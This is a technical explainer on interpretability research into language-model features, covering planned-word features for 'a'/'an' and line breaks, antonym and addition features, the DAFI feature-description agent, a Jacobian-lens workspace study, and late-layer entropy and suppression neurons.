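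The article task contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". Each prompt begins with a completed example, because the models otherwise tend not to produce an article at all. The verb task has 360 examples. For each word, the researchers measured recall, the share of cases requiring that word in which the model predicted it. All the Qwen-3 models did well on the more common words, "a" and "are", so the useful comparison is on the other two:

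| Model size | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Zero, because they always choose "a" | Very low |
| 4B | Intermediate | Just below chance |
| 8B | Higher than at 4B | Perfect |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Perfect |

The smaller models can do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still wrote the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog". They struggle to compute the number one token earlier, or to use it to choose the verb. On the article task, the 4B and 8B models had far fewer active features for the planned word when they failed than when they succeeded, so their failures often seem to begin when they don't represent a candidate word.

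In the 14B model's graph for the financial records prompt, an "accountant" feature activates features that promote the start of that word. These in turn activate features that promote "an". All of these features are active at "is", the last token of the prompt.

To test the pattern across the dataset, Hanna and Ameisen automatically selected features that were active at the last token and met at least one of two conditions: the feature promoted the planned word or its beginning, or the planned word appeared in at least five of the feature's ten most strongly activating texts. They set these features' activations to zero in examples the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five in examples it had answered incorrectly.

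Zeroing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a". This makes sense if the models choose "a" by default and need the planned noun mainly to override that default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not improve performance. Boosting the original features worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that these models have a similar mechanism but often activate it too weakly.

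### Freezing the other features

A one-step explanation also fits these results. The decoder vector of the "accountant" feature might happen to point partly towards the unembedding vector for "an". If a general mechanism promoted both articles whenever an article should come next, this small direct effect on the output would be enough to favour "an" over "a".

Hanna and Ameisen removed any indirect effect by changing the planning features while holding all the model's other features at their original values. Zeroing the planning features then hurt performance less, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. The direct effect therefore cannot explain the original results, and later features carry much of the influence. The test doesn't establish that these later features are the "say an" features in the graph.

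One could also object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, so choosing "an" is just writing its first part. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found the same pattern. Zeroing and boosting the features for the number changed the choice of verb, and both interventions had less effect when the other features were frozen. However, the direct effect was somewhat larger than in the article task.

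In ordinary stories from TinyStories, however, steering with the same features often made the models write the planned word, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the features don't promote articles directly. It also suggests that a model can write the planned word too early if that word is a strong enough candidate and the context doesn't call for an article first.

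Results in other languages are more mixed. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the planned noun in one sentence and added those from another, testing all combinations of ten sentences. The expected measure word appeared in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. Freezing later features roughly halved the effect, so a large part of it was direct. The researchers suggest that some measure words are close enough in meaning to their nouns that a feature for the noun promotes them anyway. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", they had few planning features, and interventions had little effect.

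Hanna and Ameisen offer a possible reason why the mechanism appears only in larger models. A model has to learn both to represent the later word and to adapt the earlier one, and how it must adapt the earlier word differs from task to task. Ordinary training may also do little to teach this. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction still starts from the correct text, so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

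### Breaking a line before a long word

When a model writes text with a fixed line width, it similarly has to determine whether the next word fits on the current line and, if not, write a newline first. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

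In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. The attribution graph shows these steps:

1. Features for the length of the current line and the width of earlier lines activate a "boundary detecting" feature, which represents how close the end of the line is.
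2. A "say aluminum" feature represents the likely next word.
3. The boundary feature and "say aluminum" together activate a "break predictor" in a late layer.
4. The break predictor raises the logit of the newline and lowers the logit of "aluminum".

The break predictor is the most influential feature in the graph, and its two largest inputs are "say aluminum" and the boundary feature. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each kind of feature's activations over many combinations of remaining space and next-word length. The boundary feature responds when the line is nearly full, whatever the next word is, while break predictors respond only when the next word is too long to fit. They also found "break suppressors", which respond when the word just fits and make a newline less likely.

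About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. If i characters remain and the next word needs j, a feature can detect whether j is greater than i by taking a weighted sum of the two representations and applying a threshold. In the example, 8 characters remain and the next word needs 10, so the line should break.

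A boundary drawn from average activations separated real cases with an AUC of 0.91, meaning it had a 91% chance of ranking a randomly chosen place where the line should break above one where it should not. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's incorrect predictions of the next word, because the averages used the true next word.

A model could also make this decision without singling out a candidate, by adding up the probabilities of all the words that are too long and transferring the total to the newline. The words that fit would keep their relative probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions on the same prompt without newlines, and found the two distributions were quite different. Haiku doesn't seem to use this general method, which makes a decision based on one or a few leading candidates more likely.

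The causal evidence is stronger for the line length than for the word. The researchers could change whether Haiku predicted a newline by editing its representation of the current line's length or of the characters remaining. Replacing "say aluminum" with a feature for a short word such as "tin" would test the word's effect in the same way. If the graph is right, the break predictor should turn off and the model should continue on the same line.

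The example is only a mild exception to the depth gradient. "Say aluminum" has to be in an earlier layer than the break predictor, but the break predictor is late, and the comparison is clear at about 90% depth. "Say aluminum" could therefore be quite close to the final layer and still feed into the break predictor.

### A candidate as an input

In all four cases, the model represents something it could say and then uses that representation to decide what to say next. What happens to the candidate differs:

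| Candidate | What it combines with | Next token | When the model writes the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capital city | Texas | "Austin" | Immediately, in a more specific form |
| 9 | A multiplication still to do | "27" | Never |
| "accountant" | The need for an article | "an" | One token later |
| "aluminum" | Too little space on the line | A newline | After the newline |

To check whether a word fits, or needs "an" before it, a model has to use the word early enough that later layers can act on the result. The check may take very few layers if it only compares two lengths, but a longer calculation takes more.

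This arrangement also allows a feature's direct and indirect effects to conflict. "Say a capital" favours "Austin" by both routes, but "Say aluminum" promotes "aluminum" directly while making it less likely through the break predictor. Ablating "Say aluminum" could therefore make "aluminum" more or less likely as the next token, depending on which route is stronger. A researcher who measured only the total effect might conclude that the feature has little to do with the word it promotes.

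### Output features or concept features

A feature that promotes a word might exist to promote it, or might represent a concept and raise the word's logit as a side effect. The text that activates the feature can help distinguish these cases. Hanna and Ameisen report that their planning features seem to represent the planned word in general, as the "green" feature does in Haiku, rather than being specific to planning. In the Spanish task, where one answer is "el pulpo" (the octopus), the features they found respond to the target word in English, which makes it hard to describe the octopus feature as a "say pulpo" feature.

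Hanna and Ameisen used the freezing test to measure the "accountant" feature's effect on the article, and the result shows that the feature is not simply a "say an" feature. The test could also provide evidence about whether it is a "say accountant" feature, but this would require measuring the feature's effect on the logit of "accountant" with the later features frozen.

Even a large direct effect on that logit could be incidental to the choice of article. One could test this by removing the part of the feature's decoder vector w that points towards the word's unembedding vector u:

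new w = w − (w · u / ‖u‖²) × u

If the model still produced "an" after this change, the feature's direct promotion of "accountant" would play no part in selecting the article. If it switched to "a", the later features would seem to depend on the same direction that promotes the word, which would be better evidence that the model uses a candidate output as an input.

Some decisions depend on a particular word, so representing its meaning isn't enough. The concept of someone who keeps financial records doesn't determine the article, because "bookkeeper" takes "a" and "accountant" takes "an". Similarly, whether a line has to break depends on the number of characters in "aluminum", not on anything about the metal. An output feature is a natural place to find this kind of information. In the arithmetic problem, the model needs only the value 9, not the token "9", so making that token more likely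 looks more like a side effect.

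## Middle-layer features with a clear trigger and a clear effect

Although middle-layer features are usually hard to describe from either end, some have a trigger and an effect that are both easy to state.

A feature's trigger and effect can involve different concepts. One feature could respond to words about money and promote more of them, while another responds to the same words but promotes the names of countries. Both would have a clear trigger and a clear effect, but a label such as "money" would describe only the trigger of the second feature, while it would describe both the trigger and the effect of the first.

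### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each case, the final token position activated a group of middle-layer antonym features, which are active just before the model gives the opposite of a recent adjective in any language. The graphs for the three prompts contain 27 multilingual features, 20 of which were active on every prompt. Only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning, so the most important features varied more between languages than the active features did.

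To test what the antonym features do, the researchers used an English prompt for a synonym of "small" to find a similar group of synonym features at the same depth. When they suppressed the antonym features in each language and added the synonym features, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. The "say large" features weakened, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same.

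The synonym features came from an English prompt but produced a correct answer in Chinese, so they must do more than promote English words such as "little". The antonym features don't seem to promote a fixed set of words either. In another experiment, the researchers left them unchanged and replaced the features for size at the word "small" with features for heat. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The antonym features therefore perform an operation whose result depends on the adjective.

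The swap required unnaturally strong activations. The answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their activation on the original synonym prompt, a threshold that was similar in all three languages. The main results use six times that activation. Such strong activations may be necessary because adding one group of features while suppressing the other partly cancels out. The two groups are more alike than their effects suggest. Every antonym encoder vector has a positive dot product with every synonym encoder vector, and even the most opposed pair of decoder vectors points only slightly in opposite directions.

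An attribution graph does not show well how the antonym features work. They seem to influence the "say large" features largely by changing which earlier tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot show this step, and Lindsey and colleagues call the case a kind of counterexample to their method. A list of promoted tokens would not show it either. The effect is clear only because the researchers intervened in the model.

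### A feature for adding 6 and 9

One feature in Haiku's addition circuit responds when one of the numbers being added ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and it activates later features for a sum that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded which features were active at the equals sign. Of these prompts, 200 meet the feature's condition. For 36 + 59, those later features combine with a separate estimate that the sum is near 92, and the model answers "95".

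The researchers call this a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. In the graph it comes after features for the individual numbers and before features for the sum, although this order doesn't give its exact layer.

The same feature is active in ordinary documents that contain no explicit addition:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. One begins at minute 6, and the model predicts that it will end at minute 45.
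- In a business table, costs rise by nearly $9,000 per row. After $26,880, the next figure begins with 35.
- In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995.

To see what triggers the feature, a reader has to work out which digits the model must add in these texts. From the texts alone, the reader might think it responds to tables and references.

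The citation's graph contains five features that also appear in plain addition problems. They combine with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for those founded in years ending in 0. Suppressing the lookup feature changed the prediction, mainly through the later sum features. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

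This is a strong test of the label. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the last digit should become 8 if the label is right, and it did, in a text with no plus sign. However, the test covers only one citation, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that it should add there.

### Describing both ends automatically

Both Haiku examples come from a selected set of successful cases, so they don't show how common such features are. *From Input to Output* (September 2026) provides a larger sample. It introduces Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation (DAFI), an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each SAE feature, DAFI writes separate descriptions of what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are connected. It then tests and revises them for up to ten rounds.

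The researchers applied DAFI to 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 50 from each of layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. Each description has its own score.

For the input score, DeepSeek writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some near misses that should not:

A = share of matching prompts that activate the feature

B = share of near misses that do not

input score = 2AB / (A + B)

A feature passes if A and B are both at least 0.8. The published averages are consistent with five prompts of each kind per feature. If so, a feature needs at least four out of five correct on both to pass.

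For the output score, DAFI amplifies the feature in text that already activates it. It records the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most, and DeepSeek judges which of them fit the description:

output score = (rise in matching tokens − fall in matching tokens) / total rise

Suppose that amplifying a feature raises the logit of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" matches "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The broader description "words for animals' characters" also matches "fierce", so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. Both scores are above the pass mark of 0.5.

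The functional score is DeepSeek's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the proposed connection. The pass mark is 4.

By these standards, 215 of the 250 features (86%) have both a clear trigger and a clear effect, and 200 of those also have a well-supported connection between the two. The table shows the average scores after revision and the share of features that passed all three tests before and after revision.

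| Layer | A | B | Output score | Functional score | Passed all three before | Passed all three after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.682 | 3.94 | 10% | 84% |
| 6 | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.714 | 3.86 | 6% | 74% |
| 12 | 0.948 | 0.900 | 0.664 | 3.92 | 6% | 74% |
| 18 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.719 | 3.94 | 4% | 78% |
| 24 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.697 | 4.28 | 14% | 90% |

At least 37 of the 50 features in layer 12 therefore have both a clear trigger and a clear effect. Layer 12 scores slightly lower than layers 0 and 24, but with 50 features per layer, the gap between layers 12 and 0 could easily be chance. The gap between layers 12 and 24 is about two standard errors. If these scores are right, middle-layer features of this kind are not exceptions.

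### What the revisions add

Few features passed all three tests on DAFI's first attempt, so the high pass rate depends on the revisions. Some revisions clearly uncover real information. For example, none of Gemma's 255,994 ordinary tokens activated one layer-18 feature when DAFI presented each token on its own. When DAFI put "Despite" in front, 39 of them did, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to respond to good qualities that follow "Despite", a clear trigger that a search over single tokens can't find.

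*From Input to Output* also compares DAFI with Token Change, an existing method that describes a feature from the tokens whose probabilities change when the feature is amplified. On 100 of the same features, Token Change had an average output score of 0.194 at layer 12 and 0.461 at layer 24, compared with 0.617 and 0.733 for DAFI. Some middle-layer features may therefore look obscure only because a quick method describes them poorly.

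But DAFI also has an advantage in this comparison because it revises its descriptions to raise the same score. It can change the prompt, the token position and the amplification strength, and it keeps its best round. More rounds give it more chances to find a setting in which the promoted tokens form a tidy group. The paper doesn't report how often DAFI would find passing descriptions for random directions in the residual stream. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 86% comes from the features rather than the search.

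DAFI's results were also weaker on 100 features from Qwen3-1.7B, using another type of SAE. Even when the agent could use lessons from its work on Gemma, the average output score was 0.49 and the average functional score was 3.4, both below the pass marks. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the agent went through only about 1.5 rounds per feature on Qwen, compared with 2.9 on Gemma. Still, the high pass rate in Gemma may not hold for other models and dictionaries.

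### The same concept or a different one

*From Input to Output* sorts the 215 features that have a clear trigger and a clear effect into three classes, based on how the two are related. In "Equivalent" features, the trigger and effect share the same core concept. In "Shift" features, they involve different concepts with an identifiable connection, and in "Break" features, they have no established connection. A language model helped assign the classes, and the researchers reviewed them.

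Shift is the largest class, at 63.7%. Together with Break, it accounts for 70.7% of the features, so fewer than a third are Equivalent. These are some of the paper's examples:

| Feature | What activates it | What it promotes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, 14100 | "tourism" | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Shift |
| Layer 12, 4710 | Currency terms | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" | Shift |
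| Layer 24, 7800 | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Equivalent |
| Layer 0, 2610 | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" | Break |

Some middle-layer features need two descriptions. The tourism feature, for example, needs "tourism" for the text that activates it and "holiday destinations" for the places it promotes. Haiku's lookup feature would also be a Shift, since it turns a 6 and a 9 into a 5. The antonym features fit the scheme less well because their effect is an operation on another word, and the classes compare only input and output concepts.

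A Break means that the researchers found no good evidence of a connection, though one may still exist. The distinction between Equivalent and Shift is also unclear. A layer-24 feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counts as a Shift, although it is much like the feature for construction materials.

The paper doesn't give the shares of the three classes in each layer, so it can't show whether Shifts are especially common in the middle. They occur at both ends of the model. For example, a layer-0 feature responds to the name of Mswati III, the king of Eswatini, and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King".

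### How reliable the judgements are

The input score depends least on a language model's judgement, because DeepSeek writes the prompts but Gemma's activations determine whether they succeed. The output score relies on DeepSeek to match tokens with descriptions, and the functional score depends entirely on DeepSeek's judgement. DeepSeek also wrote the descriptions, which might have biased its judgements in their favour.

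To check for this, the researchers gave the same evidence to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without DeepSeek's scores or reasons. The two models agreed on 87.1% of the pass decisions for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score. This agreement makes it less likely that DeepSeek simply favored its own work, although two language models could share the same bias.

In a smaller human check, two of the paper's authors independently rated 40 features without seeing DAFI's scores. One agreed with DAFI's pass decisions on the connection between trigger and effect for 38 features, and the other for 37. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the functional scores.

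This agreement is encouraging, but the sample deliberately included low, middle and high functional scores, and clear successes and failures are easier to agree on than borderline cases. Many of DAFI's results are borderline. Raising the functional pass mark from 4 to 5 would cut the share of features that pass all three tests from 80% to 16.4%.

The two people agreed less about how to classify the features, choosing the same class for only 70% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.58). They also rated how well the descriptions fitted each end, but the paper reports no agreement figures for those ratings. The human check therefore gives stronger support to DAFI's judgement that a connection exists than to the figure of 215 features or the exact split between the classes. It seems safe to say that many features have different concepts at their two ends, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise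 as 70.7%.

### Why another measure finds so few

In the same family of models, Arad and colleagues found only a few features that scored high on both input and output. This is compatible with DAFI's result because the two papers use different definitions of a feature with a clear trigger and a clear effect.

Arad and colleagues calculate both scores from one list of tokens, whereas DAFI allows separate descriptions of a feature's input and output. Suppose the list for the tourism feature contained destinations. Steering might make them more likely, but the input score would be zero because "tourism" would not be on the list. If the list instead contained forms of "tourism", the input score would be high, but amplifying the feature might not make those words more likely. Either list could cause the feature to fail one of the two tests, even though its trigger and effect are clear.

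Arad and colleagues give a feature with a small effect an output score close to zero, whereas DAFI's output score ignores the size of the effect because it divides by the total rise in the logits. If every change in the example with "cute" and "lovely" were a hundred times smaller, DAFI's score would be the same. A feature can therefore pass DAFI's test by slightly raising the logits of a coherent group of words that the model would still almost never write. DAFI also measures the effect in text that activates the feature, where it may be clearer than on the neutral prompt that Arad and colleagues use.

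These differences probably matter most in the early and middle layers, where features tend to have small direct effects. Arad and colleagues' measure is better for telling whether a feature makes the model write particular words. DAFI's is better for features whose trigger and effect differ, but its scores don't show how much the effect matters.

A steering test provides some evidence that two descriptions are useful in practice. *From Input to Output* takes 500 pairs of features and concepts from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and uses AxBench to rate how well steering with each feature expresses its concept. A language model then uses DAFI's descriptions and scores to select promising features. The results are compared by the area under the curve of average rating against the number of pairs the filter keeps. This area is 23.2% larger with DAFI than with no filter, and 30.5% larger than with Arad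 and colleagues' output score.

Those figures imply that filtering by output score was slightly worse than not filtering at all. That doesn't refute the gains Arad and colleagues found in Gemma-2-9B, because the two tests differ in model size, judge, instructions and method of choosing the steering strength. Layer 20 is also more than three-quarters of the way up Gemma-2-2B, so the test provides little evidence about middle-layer features.

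### The depth at which words become readable

DAFI describes individual features, while *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) looks for anything in the residual stream that Claude could put into words. The term "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. Anthropic's post about the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), starts with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and control.

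The study's Jacobian lens, which also revealed the planned rhyme "fight", multiplies the residual stream h at layer ℓ by a matrix J before applying the unembedding. J estimates how later layers usually transform the stream:

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at layer ℓ and position t)

lens reading = softmax(unembedding × norm(J × h))

The average covers position t and all later positions t′ in 1,000 texts. If J left h unchanged, the lens would give the same result as applying the unembedding directly to h.

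In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings become meaningful about 38% of the way through the layers. From there to about 92%, they often name concepts that are neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. So representations tied to particular words appear well before the last few layers, where such representations mainly serve to predict the next token.

The direct reading misses some of them. On a prompt that the model completes with "red", the lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. Below a depth of about 58%, the direct reading gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The activations in those layers have an effect describable in words, but it depends on how later layers use them.

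The study includes an example similar to Haiku's antonym circuit. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", "opposite" appears in its middle-layer readings, followed by the English words "big" or "large" and then the Chinese answer, 大 ("big"). When the researchers swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). This swap changed a candidate answer, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed the operation, but both experiments showed middle-layer representations that work across languages.

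Intermediate results appear in order as well. In Claude Opus 4.5, the top reading on "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" is 21 at a depth of about 71%. The next intermediate result, 42, follows about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, becomes the top reading only in the final layers. The researchers confirmed with activation patching that each number affects the computation at these same depths.

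The starting point of 38% is less certain than these examples, because it comes mainly from lens statistics, and the lens may not work in early layers. One experiment avoids this problem by replacing a word's embedding with a mixture of two country names and gradually changing the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something seems to change at that depth, but the experiment doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

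A representation can also have a clear function without being readable in this way. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the readings. Swapping the vectors corresponding to numbers in the forties with those corresponding to numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

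The study also compared the lens with SAE features and found that only a small fraction have decoder vectors aligned with its word vectors. Most of the others represent syntax and other low-level information. This seems to conflict with DAFI, which found a clear effect for at least 37 of 50 features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but the models, dictionaries and standards all differ. A feature aligns with the lens only if it favours a few particular words across many contexts, whereas it passes DAFI's output test if one description covers enough of the tokens it promotes in the texts DAFI selects. Many middle-layer features may therefore pass DAFI's test while only a minority strongly affect specific words.

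## Late-layer features best described by their context

Only about half the last-layer features in Llama-3.1-8B can be clearly described by the tokens they promote, according to Liu and Deng's measure. That share is low given that features so near the output have few other ways to affect the text. Some of the rest may promote a varied group of words that the measure doesn't detect, since DAFI described a clear effect for at least 45 of the 50 layer-24 features tested in Gemma-2-2B.

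For some late features, a list of promoted tokens doesn't explain what the feature does. The feature may lower a token's score, change the model's confidence without favouring any token, or represent something that an earlier layer computed. If it is below the last layer, it may also mostly affect the processing of later tokens, through attention. A label based on the text that activates such a feature may be the easiest to write without being the most accurate.

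### Lowering the score of the likely next token

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often saw late-layer features that activate just before a particular token and strongly lower its logit, like the one that lowers "Austin". Another, active in the carrot couplet, lowers "rabbit" but raises the fragments "ra" and "bit". The researchers tentatively call these "confidence reduction features". They don't know why they are so common, or why they are prominent only in late layers.

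The fragments make the confidence explanation less certain for "rabbit". If the feature moves probability from "rabbit" to "ra", the model might still write the same word in pieces. Ablating the feature would help test the explanation. If the feature does reduce confidence, ablating it should raise the total probability of writing "rabbit" in any form, and the model should become overconfident over many texts.

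Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) had already found similar units in smaller models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding to see how the neuron affects every token in the vocabulary. Some neurons, which they call prediction neurons, strongly raise the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of such a set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

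The team counted prediction and suppression neurons in five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random starting weights. Prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the model until the very end, where the number of suppression neurons rose sharply. Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, the team repeated the count in five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and got largely the same result.

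Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is one they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years, for example, tends to activate just before a year such as "1970". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. In their view, many prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens work as an ensemble, whose combined estimate is more reliable than any single neuron's. This fits the confidence explanation for Haiku's features, although the GPT-2 neurons suppress whole classes of tokens, while the Haiku examples each target one word.

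A good label for these features needs both the trigger and the suppressed token, as in "lowers 'Austin' where it is likely". The context alone is not enough, because "active where 'Austin' is the likely next token" fits a "say Austin" feature equally well, and that feature has the opposite effect. The top of the output list doesn't help either, because the strongest effect is at the bottom. These are output features with a negative sign, and the context explains when they act.

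They can also distort the measured effects of other features. Suppose the suppression of "Austin" grows with the model's confidence in that answer. Ablating a "say Austin" feature would then also weaken the suppression, so the "Austin" logit would fall by less than the feature's direct effect. Gurnee and colleagues think suppression neurons may help explain "self-repair", in which a model partly compensates for the loss of a component.

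### Changing confidence through the final normalization

A late feature can change every token's probability without promoting any of them. Before the unembedding reads the residual stream, the model rescales it. The version in Gemma and Llama, called RMSNorm, divides each number in the stream by the root mean square of all n of them (leaving out some learned weights):

normalized xᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

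Suppose the stream has four numbers. The unembedding uses the first for "cat" and the second for "dog", and does not use the other two. If the stream is (3, 0, 0, 0), its root mean square is 1.5, so "cat" gets a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 0. If these are the only two words, "cat" has a probability of 88%. If a feature then writes 4 in the third place, the root mean square rises to 2.5. The logit of "cat" falls to 1.2 and its probability to 77%, although the feature changed only a number that the unembedding does not use.

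A suppression feature could get the same result by subtracting 0.8 from the logit of "cat", but it would also make "cat" less likely where "dog" was already more likely. The rescaling brings the two probabilities closer together in both cases and never changes which word is more likely.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that seems to work this way. It has the 15th-largest weights of the model's 98,304 neurons, yet its direct effect is more uniform across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron. Training penalises large weights, so the neuron presumably does something useful. When the researchers artificially increased its activation, the normalization divided by a larger number and the prediction became more spread out (its entropy rose), while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. They named it an entropy neuron.

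Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism on ordinary text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value, once letting the normalization's divisor change in response and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two versions changed the loss by about the same amount. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed made the change much smaller, so most of their effect goes through the normalization. The team also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models.

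These neurons need to write to directions that have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen such directions in GPT-2 Small, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them. One might have expected the model to use every direction it has, because its unembedding must turn 768 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this mechanism by replacing the varying divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant and fine-tuning the models to work without it. In the altered GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer changed the loss. Fine-tuning alone explains part of this, because the neurons also mattered less in a control model that kept its normalization, but their effect disappeared completely only without the varying divisor. The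 altered model was also more confident, with its average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53, although the researchers suspect that other changes contributed.

The same study shows that the normalization also makes ordinary token readings less exact. Researchers usually estimate a component's direct effect on the logits by holding the divisor fixed. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, this estimate was off by an average of 49% of the true direct effect's typical size.

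Repetition is one context that activates entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each twice in a row. The model became much more confident on the second copy, since it could predict each token from the first copy. The team then capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, and the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to a further 70%. Disabling attention heads that detect repetition lowered the neuron's activation, so the neuron seems to respond to a signal from those heads.

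The label "repeated text" is still incomplete, because the same neuron also activated on an ordinary web page where the model wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy". There, the neuron made the error less severe. In general, it made correct predictions slightly worse and reduced the severity of confident errors. "Makes the prediction less confident" covers both cases better than any description of the text.

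Later studies qualify this account. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines how models respond when a statement in the prompt conflicts with what they learned in training. It reports that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, ablating entropy neurons had a larger effect on which source the model used than about 99% of control ablations did. It concludes that the neurons inhibit copying from the context. Rescaling alone can't change which token ranks first, so if the model gave a different top answer, these neurons must also affect particular tokens directly. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions largely share the same entropy neurons, so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence.

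Dictionaries also contain features of this kind. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. It measured how much of each feature's encoder vector lies in the ten directions that least affect the unembedding's output. The share exceeded 0.2 for only 0.4% of features. But three-quarters of those features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and they make up 40% of all features that are active this often.

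These features are hard to interpret from their inputs or outputs. Their activations on individual tokens follow no obvious pattern, and their top output tokens are mostly ones that rarely appeared in training. Ablating feature 14325 lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and the effect shrank considerably when the researchers froze the normalization. The activations of this feature and a second one that points the opposite way together closely track the model's entropy. Other features in the group had little effect on entropy, so a feature that writes to these directions doesn't necessarily regulate confidence.

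Stolfo and colleagues describe another kind of neuron that a short token list can't capture. "Token frequency neurons" raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Its top tokens would presumably be a jumble of rare tokens, although its effect across the whole vocabulary is simple to describe.

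In these cases, the best description covers the whole output distribution. A context label may be easier to write for a neuron that responds to repetition, but it doesn't work for the Gemma features.

### Information carried up from earlier layers

Some late features are best described by their context because the late layer didn't compute them. A residual-stream SAE also has to represent what earlier layers wrote to the stream, whereas a transcoder covers only one MLP's output. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 adds a vector that marks the text as a legal document, and no later layer removes it. The SAEs for layers 5 to 24 will all tend to learn a "legal document" feature, because the vector is in the stream at each of those layers. Among the transcoders, only the one for layer 5 needs such a feature. In this example, the late SAE feature may have no clear effect on the next token, but its trigger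 is as clear as in layer 5.

Researchers look for carried features by matching dictionaries from different layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) multiplies the decoder vectors of one layer's SAE by the encoder vectors of another's. A large product means the first feature's output would activate the second, so the first is a possible ancestor. The paper cites work from 2024 for the claim that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers.

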